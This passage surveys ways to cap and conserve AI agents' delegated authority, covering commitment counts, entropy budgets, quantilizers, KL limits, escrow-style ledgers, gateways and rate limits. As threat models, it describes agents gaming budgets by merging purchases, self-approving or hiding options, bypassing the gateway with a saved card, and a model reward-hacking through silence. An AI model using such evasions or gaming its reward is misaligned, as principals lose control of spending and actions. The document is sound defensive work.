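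Another approach counts one decision each time an agent commits the company to something without a supervisor's approval. Comparing quotes and drafting orders don't count, so nobody has to divide the agent's reasoning into separate choices.

*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which commitments are easy to count. Each agent, and each layer that supervises agents, has a clock that ticks when it commits a change. When a supervising layer commits a change, everyone beneath it must agree, and their clocks tick along with its own. An agent may also commit a change alone, without moving the clock above, if the layer directly above permits it. So a lower clock can run ahead of the one above it but never fall behind. In one of Gopinath's examples, the upper clock reads two and the lower clock reads four because the lower agent has made two commitments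 alone. A company could set a budget for that difference.

A second example shows what the budget would miss. Two agents share a spending limit of 10, and their supervisor signs only totals of up to 5. The first agent spends 2. The supervisor signs for this, and in the same step the second agent receives permission to act alone. The second agent then spends 6. The orchestrator checks that 2 + 6 is within 10 and commits the change without asking the supervisor. The supervisor then withdraws the permission, but the total is already 8. The signed record still shows 2, and the supervisor would not have signed for 8.

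Only one commitment in this story lacks a signature, so a budget of one unsigned commitment would have allowed it. The count would still have been one if the second agent had spent 1 or 8. An agent can exploit this by merging six unsigned purchases of 1, which use six units of the budget, into a single purchase of 6, which uses one. Gopinath writes that "between the supervisor's signatures, only the guardrail stands", and the guardrail here is the limit of 10. A company that counts unsigned commitments must therefore also limit their size. If it allows three, each of at most $5,000, the unsigned total can't exceed $15,000.

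The company also has to decide whose signature counts. In Gopinath's model, a sub-agent that wants to act alone needs permission only from the layer directly above it. If an orchestrator's approval counted as a signature, the orchestrator could have its sub-agents propose every order and then approve them all, which would leave no unsigned orders even though the principal had seen none of them. For a budget on the whole chain, the signature has to come from the principal or from someone outside the chain whom the principal has chosen.

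*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts the actions that do need a person's approval. In its tests, an agent must ask for approval only when the system can't establish that an action complies with a security policy. The paper measures how many tasks the agent completes with no more than k approvals, and treats an agent that needs fewer as more autonomous. Here k is a budget for the supervisor's attention. A company may want to limit both unsigned commitments and requests for approval, but a tighter limit on one makes the other limit harder to keep, because an agent that can't ask must either act alone or stop.

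### Discretion measured in bits

A signature shows who approved a choice but not how much the choice settled, which information theory can measure in bits. A choice between two equally likely options is one bit, and a choice among n equally likely options is log₂ n bits. Weaver (1949) described information in this sense as "a measure of your freedom of choice when you select a message". That is close to what discretion means, so an agent's discretion could be budgeted in bits.

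Suppose the purchasing orchestrator may choose among eight suppliers and then among four delivery plans, and the company considers every option equally likely. The supplier is a choice of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the plan is a choice of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The chain rule for entropy, which Claude Shannon set out in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gives the total:

H(supplier, plan) = H(supplier) + H(plan | supplier) = 3 + 2 = 5 bits

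H stands for entropy, the amount of choice or uncertainty, and the bar means "once the supplier is known". The total is still 5 bits if one agent picks from all 32 combinations at once, because log₂ 32 = 5. It is also 5 bits if the orchestrator narrows the suppliers to two (2 bits), the laptop agent chooses between those two (1 bit), and a third agent picks the delivery plan (2 bits). The total discretion stays the same however the agents divide the work, so the unit satisfies conservation without any special rule.

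This is no accident. Shannon required that breaking a choice into successive choices should leave the total unchanged. Together with two milder conditions, that requirement leaves only one possible formula, apart from the size of the unit:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

where the p's are the probabilities of the options. If the company expects its regular supplier half the time and each of the other seven equally often, the choice of supplier is 2.4 bits instead of 3. That figure is an average, and a ledger has to charge for the choice the agent actually made. The natural charge is −log₂ p, which is 1 bit for the regular supplier and 3.8 bits for any other. These charges also add up along a chain of choices, as long as each probability takes the earlier choices into account.

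Adding the separate entropies is safe even when the choices depend on each other, because the sum can overstate the total but never understate it. Suppose each supplier offers only one delivery plan, and each plan is available from two suppliers. Choosing the supplier then settles the plan, so the real total is 3 bits, while a ledger that added the two entropies would record 5.

This measure is hard to apply without a list of options. If the gateway offers eight approved suppliers, choosing one uses at most 3 bits of the budget, but nobody has such a list for the wording of an email or the design of a marketing plan. The probabilities also depend on what the observer knows. If an agent always picks the cheapest supplier, its choice gives no information to someone who knows that rule and the prices, but it gives 3 bits to someone who knows neither and considers all eight suppliers equally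 likely.

An agent that writes its own list can also lower the charge. If the orchestrator quietly drops six of the eight suppliers and asks the laptop agent to choose between the other two, the ledger records 1 bit instead of 3. The missing 2 bits measure the orchestrator's power to select which options others see, described in the previous section. A ledger can charge for them only if it has the original list.

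### Eight fonts and one payment

Even with a perfect list, bits don't measure what is at stake. Choosing among eight equally likely fonts for a letter uses 3 bits, as does choosing among eight equally likely suppliers. Deciding whether to send a large payment uses 1 bit if the two answers are equally likely. A budget of 3 bits would therefore let an agent choose one font or decide whether to send each of three large payments.

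Information theory, by design, does not measure stakes. Weaver warned that information in this sense has nothing to do with meaning, and that a message full of meaning can carry as much information as pure nonsense.

Rarity is a poor guide to harm, so the proposal can't rely on dangerous options being unlikely. If a payment of that size normally goes out once in 1,000 cases, sending it would use about 10 bits, but so would choosing a font that the company's staff pick once in 1,000 letters. The company could instead assign the probabilities according to how dangerous each option is. It would then be measuring harm directly, with all the difficulties of a loss budget and the extra step of taking a logarithm.

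Averages make this worse. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) studies how far a system that advises on decisions can move from its default answers under a limit on divergence, a measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. The divergence needed to reverse a yes-or-no recommendation rises steeply as the default becomes more certain. But by the paper's formula, a divergence of only about 2.3 bits, still less than for the choice of font, is enough to make a system that refuses a payment 99 per cent of the time refuse it only half the time.

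### Optimisation power

Researchers have published several measures of this kind for other purposes. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes ranking all possible outcomes by preference, finding the share that are at least as good as the one an agent achieved, and converting that share to bits, with smaller shares giving more bits. Achieving the best of eight outcomes scores 3 bits, the second best scores 2, and the worst scores 0.

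This measure is backwards for an authority budget, because an agent that picks the worst of eight suppliers uses none of its budget if the company's preferences set the ranking. If the agent's own preferences set it, whoever keeps the ledger has to know what they are. The essay also gives an extreme version of the payment example, in which setting a single switch takes one bit and decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Yudkowsky adds that nobody will be able to calculate exact values for most real problems.

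*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review, looks for a version that also reflects how much better one outcome is than another, which a budget for authority would need. One candidate measures each outcome's value relative to the worst possible outcome, but adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening can reduce the result almost to zero. Another restates the values in a different form, so doubling their scale doubles the number of bits. The review ends its survey with the search still open.

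### Quantilizers and harm

Quantilizers provide a better link between bits and harm. Jessica Taylor proposed them as a safer alternative to agents that always pick the highest-scoring action, in a paper announced by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (*New paper*, 2015). *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines a quantilizer as an agent that starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people have taken in similar situations, ranks those actions by its stated goal, and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action can then be more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

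With q = 1/8, the factor is 8, or 3 bits. Suppose the company's human buyers cause losses that the stated goal ignores, averaging $10 an order. A quantilizer that picks from the top eighth of their choices causes at most $80 an order in such losses on average, because it makes no choice more than eight times as likely. Each additional bit doubles that limit.

In theory, the same reasoning applies to a chain of agents. If the orchestrator picks from the top eighth of its options and a sub-agent picks from the top quarter of what remains, no combination is more than 8 × 4 = 32 times as likely as before, so the expected hidden loss is at most $320. Because the factors multiply, the bits add (3 + 2 = 5), as in a privacy budget. The agents in a chain could therefore share a 5-bit budget, and the limit on expected hidden loss would still be guaranteed.

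The guarantee depends on a trustworthy base distribution for the whole chain, including what people would have done in the sub-agents' place. The agents must also choose at random. An agent that always takes its favourite from the top eighth could pick the most harmful order every time, so the company would have to make the random draw outside the agent. Carey shows that the guarantee disappears if the unstated part of the goal can be good or bad without limit. In three simulated tasks, quantilizers did better than agents that pursued the stated goal fully, but they clearly beat plain imitation of people in only one.

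*Embedded Agency* (2019) comes closest to the problem of delegation, pointing out that a quantilizer has no special reason to make the agents it builds quantilizers too. An orchestrator could stay within 3 bits itself and create a sub-agent with no limit at all. The budget would therefore have to be imposed on sub-agents from outside, like any other budget.

### Distance from a default policy

Divergence from a default policy is the most developed of these measures, and developers already use it to limit how far training moves a language model from its starting point. The usual form, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability of taking each action and the default policy's. Like entropy, it adds up over successive steps.

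Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tested a fixed budget of this kind in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. A language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Over a 256-token conversation, the teacher could diverge from the original model by a total of 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits). With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because silence from both sides counted as neutral, which earned a steady reward. When another model compared the transcripts, it preferred the original teacher to this one 89 per cent of the time.

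The timing of the charges matters most for a budget of authority. The teacher used much of its allowance in the first few empty replies. Further empty replies used little, because the original model tends to continue whatever pattern it finds and by then predicted more of them. With the same total budget and a longer conversation, empty replies were at least as frequent. A purchasing agent with this kind of allowance could draw on it once to start using a bad supplier, and every later order from that supplier would look normal and use almost none of the budget.

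The default may also be a poor guide. Cohen and colleagues show that an agent can stay close to a model that imitates a trusted person and still do things the person would never do. This can happen because the imitator has to assign some probability to actions it can't rule out, and a capable agent can seek out those actions.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a more hopeful result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*: under certain conditions, an agent with a flawed goal can still improve on an uninformed one if a penalty keeps it close enough to uninformed behaviour. They show that a suitable penalty strength exists, but not how a company could find it.

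None of these works applies its measure to delegation. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves that a total divergence budget divides exactly into two parts, but those parts limit an imaginary adversary that disturbs a learning system, not agents sharing a task. The idea of a discretion budget for a chain of agents therefore has mathematics to draw on but remains untested.

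### Several units at once

Since every candidate fails at least one test, a company may need a vector budget, which is a list of separate limits. The purchasing orchestrator might be allowed to spend $60,000, place three orders and disclose no confidential files. The gateway allows an action only if it fits within every limit, and conservation applies to each limit separately. If the laptop agent receives $40,000 and two orders, the desk agent can have at most $20,000 and one order.

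Counting both orders and dollars can make up for the weaknesses of counting either one alone. Merging purchases of 500 desks into one order reduces the number of orders but not the amount spent. Splitting a $20,000 purchase into ten orders leaves the amount spent unchanged and uses nine more orders. An agent could avoid the order limit or obscure the price of any one purchase, but it would be hard to do both while staying within the two totals.

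This protection causes more waste. The laptop agent may have $15,000 and no orders while the desk agent has an order and no money, so neither can buy anything, though they could if they shared a budget. Separate limits also don't stop dangerous combinations, as the example of reading files and sending emails showed.

Several proposals describe autonomy with more than one number. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) sets separate budgets for observing, acting, computing and remembering. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) rates an agent on how independently it forms beliefs, acts, sets objectives and deals with other agents. These ratings describe the agent and aren't used up when it acts, so they can't serve as budget entries. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), which is about software development, comes closer. It treats autonomy as a privilege with three budgets: money and computing, the risk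 of failure, and human attention.

### Who sets the exchange rates

Sooner or later, someone will want to trade one entry for another. *Beyond Code Generation* combines its three budgets into one score and chooses the plan p that has the highest value of

E[V(p)] − λC(p) − μE[L(p)] − νH(p)

Here V is the value of the work, C is its cost, L is the loss from failures, and H is the human attention the work takes (not entropy). E is the expected value, and the weights λ, μ and ν are exchange rates.

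Suppose two plans produce equally valuable work and each use $20 of computing. The quick plan has an expected loss of $300 and takes 5 minutes of a manager's time. The careful plan has an expected loss of $100 and takes 65 minutes. With λ and μ both set to 1, the careful plan is better only if the manager's time is worth less than $200 an hour. At $300 an hour, the company would choose the quick plan. But if the losses fall on customers and the company decides to count each dollar of their losses as two, the careful plan is better again, even though the agents and the plans are the same.

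Evidence can help set some of these rates. For example, a salary is a reasonable starting point for the price of an hour. But no measurement can establish how much a customer's loss should count compared with the company's own, or how much money would justify exposing someone's medical record. If the company sets that price at $500, its formula will favor exposing the record whenever doing so saves more than $500. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) combines several safety criteria, including divergence from a default policy, into one weighted score, which requires the same kind of choice.

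Setting separate limits also involves value judgements, since someone has to choose $60,000 and three orders over $50,000 and four orders. But a limit of zero disclosures doesn't imply that enough savings would justify a disclosure, so a company should keep the entries separate unless it has a good reason to allow a particular trade.

If it does allow trades, the principal has to set the rates. Agents will favor any entry whose rate is too low, much as attackers on Ethereum chose the operations whose gas was most underpriced. An orchestrator that could set its own rates would be deciding what a customer's privacy is worth, a larger decision than any of the three orders it was given.

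## Whether a budget stays conserved when agents run in parallel and fail

Even a well-chosen unit is of little use if agents can spend it twice. Zhu and Wang give an example in which every step looks reasonable. A principal authorises two payments, and a coordinator assigns one each to workers A and B.

1. Worker B makes its payment.
2. Worker A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controlling software waits, decides that worker A has died, and returns A's unit to the coordinator.
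4. Worker B receives the returned unit and makes a second payment.
5. Worker A's original payment, which was only delayed, goes through.

The principal authorised two payments, and the workers have made three. A check on allowances, like the one in Agent Contracts, would not detect the extra payment, because the workers never hold more than two units between them. Khan's affine types wouldn't help either, since they protect a budget only inside one running program.

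### Why no timeout is long enough

When a payment request gets no reply, the controlling software can't determine whether the payment failed. The request may never have reached the payment service, or the payment may have gone through and the confirmation is late. Returning the unit to the budget is safe only in the first case. Waiting longer may make the second case less likely, but it can't rule it out.

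Many payment services won't act twice on requests that carry the same label, called an idempotency key. But A's late payment and B's second payment have different keys, so the service would accept both. The company could try to reverse the extra payment, but a reversal can fail or cost money, and by then the agents have exceeded the budget.

### The escrow method of 1986

The remedy builds on an idea from databases. Databases usually lock a record while one program changes it, so a slow program holds up all the others. O'Neil's *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986) describes a way for long-running programs to share a quantity, such as the stock of a product, by setting aside only the amount each program needs. The name comes from banking, where part of an account balance may be held for a particular purpose.

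The database grants a request only if it can fulfil it whatever happens to the other pending requests. Suppose three orders remain and two programs have each reserved one. If both go ahead, one order will be left, so the database can reserve only one for a third program. When a program finishes, the database applies its change. If the program aborts, the database discards the change and makes the reserved amount available again. The database stores each reservation alongside the quantity so that it survives a crash.

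O'Neil credits Gawlick and Reuter with similar methods, which dealt mainly with heavily used records. The escrow method was meant for long transactions, including those held up by delayed messages or a dropped connection. Later researchers used the same idea to divide spending rights among machines that are sometimes disconnected.

Zhu and Wang acknowledge that they borrowed the method, and they extend it to agents that delegate and that act outside the database. A database can use its own records to determine whether one of its programs finished or aborted. If an agent's payment request is lost, there may be no such record.

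### How a payment goes through the gateway

In Zhu and Wang's protocol, a payment by worker A takes six steps:

1. The budget consists of credits, each with one owner at a time. When the coordinator gives a credit to worker A, the ledger removes it from the coordinator's balance in the same step.
2. Worker A proposes a payment. The ledger reserves enough credit for the largest possible charge and records the exact payment, its recipient and a unique key.
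3. Before the request can leave, the ledger moves the credit from "reserved" to "quarantined", which means that the outcome is uncertain. It also signs a permit for this one payment.
4. The request goes to a gateway, which is the only route to the payment service. The gateway checks the permit and accepts each key once. If the same request arrives again, the gateway returns the earlier result without paying again.
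5. If no reply comes, the credit stays quarantined. The software can ask the gateway what happened, but a timeout or a crash never releases the credit.
6. The ledger settles the charge when it receives signed evidence. A receipt makes the actual charge permanent and releases the rest. Proof that the payment didn't happen, and can't happen later, releases everything.

For example, a reservation might cover $10 and three calls to a paid service. If the receipt shows $7.30 and one call, the ledger returns $2.70 and two calls. If a second receipt for the same payment then shows $8.20, the ledger leaves the returned amounts unchanged and flags the conflict for investigation.

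It is hard to prove that a payment didn't happen, because a supplier can truthfully report that it has no such order while the request is still on its way. The protocol therefore numbers successive versions of each credit. When the controlling software gives up on worker A, it raises the number at the gateway, which then rejects any request with the old number unless it has already accepted that request. Zhu and Wang call this a fence.

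If the gateway never accepted A's request, it can certify once the fence is up that it never will, and the ledger can then safely release the credit. If the gateway accepted the request before the fence went up, the payment may still complete, so the credit stays charged despite the fence.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters if the system crashes between them. If the request were sent before the ledger recorded it as uncertain, a crash could lead the ledger to release credit for a payment that had happened. With the protocol's order, a crash can leave credit quarantined for a request that was never sent, which wastes authority but doesn't exceed it.

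### The two conservation equations

The first equation concerns the ledger:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Available credit is what agents can still spend. Credit in transit is moving between two ledgers, and neither can spend it. Reserved credit belongs to a request that can't have been sent yet, so the ledger can safely release it after a crash. Quarantined credit belongs to a request that may have been sent. Committed credit has been spent on a confirmed action. Forfeited credit is what an administrator has written off because nobody could establish the outcome.

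The table applies the protocol to the opening example. It leaves out credit in transit and forfeited credit, which are zero throughout.

| Event | Available | Reserved | Quarantined | Committed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each worker receives one unit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Worker B pays and the receipt arrives | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Worker A reserves its unit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The ledger permits A's request to leave | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
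| The reply gets lost and A's controller times out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Worker B asks to pay again and the ledger refuses | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The gateway supplies the receipt for A's payment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The second equation concerns what happens in the outside world:

for every ι in Obs there is exactly one o such that Covered(ι, o), and Exposure ≤ B

Here ι is a single effect, such as one payment, and Obs is the gateway's record of all the effects that have happened. An operation o is the ledger's entry for one requested action. Covered(ι, o) means the entry matches the effect and the entry's credit is still charged, whether as quarantined, committed or forfeited. No operation may cover two effects, so two identical payments need two entries.

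B is the budget issued. Exposure is the actual cost of settled actions plus the largest possible cost of actions that are unresolved or written off. If agents have spent $320 of a $500 budget and a payment of up to $100 is unresolved, exposure is $420 and the agents can reserve at most $80 more.

A ledger can satisfy the first equation and still record the wrong amounts, as happened when Khan simulated a provider that under-reported its costs.

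Zhu and Wang identify four requirements that together keep the two equations consistent with each other, and show how a one-unit budget can fail if any one of them is missing. Every credit must have only one owner, one key must never produce two effects, receipts must record the full charge, and the fence must be in place before anyone reuses a credit.

### When two branches rejoin

Agents' tasks often split into branches that later merge. Suppose an orchestrator can place two more orders and lets a laptop branch and a desk branch draw on the same allowance. Both branches later report to a purchasing agent that two orders remain. If the purchasing agent added these numbers, its budget would be four orders, although the company had authorised only two.

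Zhu and Wang avoid this by treating a budget as a set of individual units instead of a number. If the units are u₁ and u₂, both branches are reporting the set {u₁, u₂}. The ledger may combine credits X₁ and X₂ only if they have no unit in common:

X₁ ∩ X₂ = ∅

The two reports fail this test, so the ledger does not combine them. If the orchestrator had given u₁ to the laptop branch and u₂ to the desk branch, the ledger could combine them into one credit for two orders. It would cancel the two old credits in the same step, and the new credit could not carry broader permission than either old one.

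An agent therefore doesn't gain budget by receiving other agents' results, even if it depends on ten branches. A branch with an unresolved payment can return only the credit that the payment doesn't affect. For large budgets, the ledger can store ranges of units instead of listing each one, as long as it can still check for overlap.

Moving credit between ledgers on different machines raises a similar problem, because the two ledgers can't update at the same instant. The sending ledger first marks the credit as in transit. A separate record then changes once, from "pending" to either "accepted" or "cancelled". If the confirmation gets lost and the sender retries, the receiver finds the earlier decision and doesn't add the credit twice.

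### Two groups that cannot reach each other

Suppose a long network fault splits a company's agents into two groups when one unit of the budget remains and neither group owns it. The company might want either group to be able to spend the unit immediately, using only what that group knows. It would also want the unit to be spent no more than once. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can guarantee both.

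The proof compares three situations. In the first, only group p receives a request to spend the unit, and it must approve because the company wants either group to be able to act. In the second, only group q receives a request, and it must approve for the same reason. In the third, both groups receive a request. Each group has the same information as when it alone received a request, so both approve and the unit is spent twice.

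The argument doesn't require a crash or an attacker. Making decisions at random doesn't help, because if each group sometimes approves a request when it alone receives one, both will sometimes approve when both receive one, so a company has to give up one of its two goals.

### Stranded authority or blocked work

The company can decide in advance which group owns each unit, so that each group can spend its own units during the fault without asking anyone. Zhu and Wang prove that the total stays within the budget as long as no credit moves between the separated groups. As in the purchasing example, this can waste units, because a group with none left has to stop even if the other has some to spare. The problem is worst with small budgets. If ten isolated groups share three orders, at least seven of them can't place any.

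Alternatively, the company can keep every unit in one central ledger. This prevents one group from holding units that another needs, but an agent that can't reach the ledger can't act, even if the whole budget is available.

Zhu and Wang combine the two approaches. Agents spend credit they already own without coordinating, and coordinate only to move credit between groups or recover it from a lost worker. To reduce waste, Zhu and Wang suggest allocating credit by expected demand, keeping small reserves in several places, and moving credit before a planned disconnection. Better forecasts would ease the trade-off but could not remove it.

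A company could also let both groups spend and accept an occasional overrun. That might be sensible for web searches, but it would defeat the purpose of having a limit for orders that can't be cancelled.

Unresolved payments also tie up authority, and an attacker can cause them deliberately. A compromised worker could start payments and withhold the results until all its credit was quarantined. Zhu and Wang therefore recommend capping how much each sub-agent can reserve.

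### Agents that ask again

An agent that gets no confirmation may propose the same action again. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested three families of models on 282 high-risk actions, simulating four kinds of uncertain outcome. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8 per cent of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58 per cent when the confirmation was lost, 46 per cent after a timeout, and 24 per cent after a delegation or restart. These rates apply only once something has gone wrong and don't measure how often that happens.

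Single-use tokens don't prevent double spending if the system issues a new token for each request. A user who confirms one transfer of $500 could pay twice, with a different valid token each time. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay. Their system, CapLease, attaches the budget to the user's confirmation of a particular action instead of to a token. Each permitted use moves from "issued" to "prepared" to "committed", and the preparation step creates a key that every retry must reuse. A sub-agent's share of the budget comes out of its parent's.

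Unlike Zhu and Wang's protocol, CapLease responds to an unknown outcome by resending the request with the same key and relying on the receiving service to recognise the key. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the process in 12,000 tests covering twelve points of failure. CapLease never exceeded the number of permitted uses. Some actions were duplicated, but only when the service didn't recognise repeated keys.

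An ordinary ledger on a server, with the same records but no token for the agent to carry, gave the same protection. This is good evidence that the protection comes from the stored record, as it did in the design for money built from object capabilities.

CapLease's budget is narrower than the three-order budget in the purchasing example, because it counts repetitions of one exact action. It could ensure that an agent places order 417 only once, but it isn't designed to let agents share a budget of three orders that they choose themselves. CapLease also depends on correct tool descriptions. When Xu and colleagues labelled tools with side effects as read-only, 97 per cent of 9,584 security tests ended in an unsafe action.

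### Replacing a request that may still arrive

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a protocol that lets an agent abandon a request and make a new one without charging the budget twice. As in Zhu and Wang, the reservation stays charged while the outcome is unknown. The system can release the reservation or transfer it to a single replacement request only after it has proof that the first request had no effect and a fence that blocks that request from arriving late.

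The outside service must give the first request a stable identity, be able to cancel it permanently, report whether it took effect, and keep that record for as long as recovery might take. If it can't do this, AID-Guard leaves the reservation charged and allows neither a retry nor a replacement.

Tong and colleagues tested these conditions on two commercial services, the payment company Stripe and the email company Resend. The Stripe tests ran in test mode, so no money moved. All 210 trials of ordinary payments, repeats, conflicts and similar cases had the expected outcome. In 30 recovery trials, Stripe cancelled the first payment, rejected a later attempt to confirm it, and accepted one replacement. In ten more, the researchers crashed their system after Stripe cancelled the payment but before the ledger recorded the cancellation. The restarted system checked with Stripe before allowing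 a replacement, and none of these trials produced a duplicate.

They also sent a confirmation and a cancellation to Stripe at the same time in 30 trials. The cancellation took effect first every time, so these trials didn't show what happens when the payment goes through first, although separate trials covered payments that completed before their replies were lost. Ten tests with scheduled emails on Resend produced no duplicates either. But Resend stores its keys for only 24 hours, so a system that recovers later than that can't rely on them.

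These tests are small, but they are the most realistic evidence for any of the three systems because they involve outside services. They also show that some services already offer what the protocol needs.

An unoptimised prototype of AID-Guard slowed a typical action from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds. It also reduced the number of ordinary tasks agents completed, from 41 to 20 of 48 for one model and from 42 to 25 for another. Most of the additional failures came from calls whose arguments didn't exactly match those approved beforehand, so the drop doesn't measure how much keeping uncertain charges reduces task completion.

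The table compares how the three systems treat a lost reply.

| System | Response to a lost reply | What makes the unit available again | What the receiving side must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Wang's protocol | Keeps the charge and asks the gateway | Proof of no effect and a fence | Recognise repeats, block late requests and report outcomes |
| CapLease | Retries with the same key | Nothing, once the use is prepared | Recognise repeats |
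| AID-Guard | Keeps the charge and looks up the result | Proof of no effect and a fence | Recognise repeats, cancel permanently, and report and retain outcomes |

### Small models and nine crashes

Zhu and Wang first tested their protocol with model checking, in which a program explores every state that a small version of a system can reach. With two units and two agents, the program found 16,592 distinct states and no violations. A separate model of splitting and rejoining, with four units, had 21 states and no violations.

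They then broke the rules on purpose. When the model refunded credit after a timeout, the checker found a counterexample only a few steps long. When the model accepted outdated credits at a join without checking for overlap, the four units became eight.

The larger model can't test for duplicated units because it gives each unit a single location by design. The proof that units have only one owner covers that case, and the smaller model can represent duplicates. AID-Guard's models are also small, with 199 and 312 states.

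For the second test, Zhu and Wang built a prototype with separate databases for the ledger and the gateway. They ran ten scenarios, killing processes nine times at points such as just before and just after the ledger saved a reservation. An independent checker found no violations, and it caught the faulty timeout refund when they added it to the prototype.

These experiments support a narrower claim than the proofs do. The prototype ran on one computer without language models or real payment services, and it didn't include joins or transfers of credit between ledgers. Zhu and Wang, who work for a company that develops governance technology for agents, haven't published the code. The case for the protocol therefore rests mainly on the proofs, which apply only when their assumptions hold.

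### No way around the gateway

The most important assumption is that agents can cause a protected effect only through the gateway. If the purchasing agent can use a company card saved in a web browser, it can place a fourth order while the ledger correctly records the three that went through the gateway. A tool that calls another tool internally can bypass the gateway in a similar way.

Tong and colleagues make this assumption explicit by listing every credential, network route and other path that could produce an effect. The list for their test system had 39 items, and they confirmed that 20 were protected and the other 19 didn't apply. But AID-Guard only checks the list and can't discover a path missing from it. When the researchers gave a separate program its own credential, the program made the same change without passing any of the checks.

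Zhu and Wang's guarantee also needs the following:

- The ledger and the gateway keep their records through a crash, and nobody tampers with them.
- The gateway recognises the same action when it arrives in different forms, and can stop an action from costing more than its reservation.
- Receipts and proofs of no effect are genuine, complete and consistent.
- The principal doesn't issue overlapping budgets, since the protocol conserves each one separately.

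Many outside services won't meet all these conditions. If a service issues receipts but can't recognise repeated requests, Zhu and Wang would never refund an uncertain charge automatically, so the credit may be lost permanently. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger can keep its totals consistent but can't guarantee anything about what the agent did.

A furniture supplier that takes orders by email may be unable to certify that a missing order will never arrive. If the agent has a budget of three orders, one lost reply would then use up a third of its authority. An employee could phone the supplier, cancel the missing order and approve another. Zhu and Wang would record that approval as a new authorisation and still count the original order against the budget.

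## A fixed total or an allowance that refills

When an employee approves another order to replace a lost one, the budget grows by one unit. If someone does this whenever the budget runs low, a limit of three orders no longer limits much. A company could instead let the budget refill at a set rate, such as three orders a week. Unlike a fixed total, a refilling allowance limits how fast an agent can act but not how much it can do over time.

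### Two hundred deletions in 90 seconds

Malhotra (2026), in *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, argues for budgets that refill. Malhotra works on Anthropic's systems for testing and merging code, and the talk begins with an agent that was supposed to delete unused workloads, which are programs running on a shared cluster of computers. One step in its selection returned nothing, which left the search without a filter, so it matched every workload. The agent deleted about 200 of them in 90 seconds. This affected the work of about 20 engineers, and some of the workloads were long training runs that may not have saved their progress.

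The agent was using its operator's credentials, so it did only what the operator was allowed to do. Older automation can fail in the same way. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes a Google engineer who tried to send one rack of machines to be erased. A faulty query sent every machine in the company's content delivery network instead, and the cleanup took two days.

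Taking away the agent's permission to delete would have prevented the accident, but a person would have had to make every legitimate deletion by hand. A neighbouring team chose an hourly cap on deletions for each kind of resource in each namespace, which is a named section of the cluster. The cluster rejects any request above the cap, and the allowance refills over time. People can bypass the cap in exceptional cases, but the bypass doesn't work inside an agent's session, so the agent has to ask a person to run the command.

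### Twenty an hour or twenty in total

The talk doesn't give the size of the cap, but suppose it is 20 deletions in any 60 minutes. The 200 deletions would then have taken at least nine hours, which is long enough for someone to notice. The agent could still delete 480 workloads in a day. A fixed total of 20 would prevent that, but it would also stop a legitimate job that needed 50 deletions.

The table compares these rules with two that combine a rate and a total.

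| Rule | Most in 90 seconds | Most in a day | Most in 30 days | A job that needs 50 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in any hour | 20 | 480 | 14,400 | Finishes after two hours |
| 20 in total | 20 | 20 | 20 | Stops after 20 |
| 20 in any hour and 60 in total | 20 | 60 | 60 | Finishes after two hours |
| 20 in any hour and 100 in any day | 20 | 100 | 3,000 | Finishes after two hours |

The third rule suits a single task, and the fourth suits an agent that cleans up every day. Without the hourly limit, a faulty filter could use up the total of 60 in seconds.

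How the allowance refills also matters. If a counter resets on the hour, an agent can delete 20 workloads at 10:59 and 20 more at 11:00. A token bucket avoids this by adding one unit every three minutes until the balance reaches 20. But an agent that starts with a full bucket can still delete 40 workloads in the first hour and 500 in the first day. Separate hourly caps of 20 for three kinds of resource in each of ten namespaces would together allow 600 deletions an hour, unless another cap limited the total.

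A rate limit mainly gives people time to intervene, so its value depends on how quickly someone notices a problem. A cap of 20 deletions an hour limits the damage to 60 if an engineer stops the agent within three hours, but allows 3,360 if nobody notices for a week. Malhotra therefore adds tripwires, which alert a person when the overall pattern of activity looks unusual. One caught an agent opening far more investigations into failed jobs than normal. Each investigation looked reasonable, but dozens of the failures had the same cause.

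### Which budgets should not refill

Refilling makes sense when what the budget protects recovers. A busy server has spare capacity again an hour later, and a tired reviewer can start fresh the next morning. Refilling doesn't suit a budget that protects confidential contracts, because a leaked contract can't be made secret again.

The clearest case for a fixed total is Wang's budget for the chance of a catastrophe, which works only while all the charges add up to no more than the original limit. If a company renewed a 5 per cent budget every day, the charges could total 150 per cent after 30 days, which is too high to put any limit on the month's risk. If each day carried an independent 5 per cent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the month would be 79 per cent. To keep the month's risk within 5 per cent, the company could allow only about 0.17 per cent a day.

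Malhotra proposes an "undo test" for deciding which actions an agent may take on its own. An action passes if the agent can restore the previous state by itself and the company could tolerate the damage from a mistake. The system records actions that pass and lets them go ahead, while a second person must approve the rest. For example, an agent may switch a new feature on and off for staff and test traffic, but it can only propose releasing the feature to customers. Deleting a running job in another engineer's namespace fails the test because nobody can restore the job as it was.

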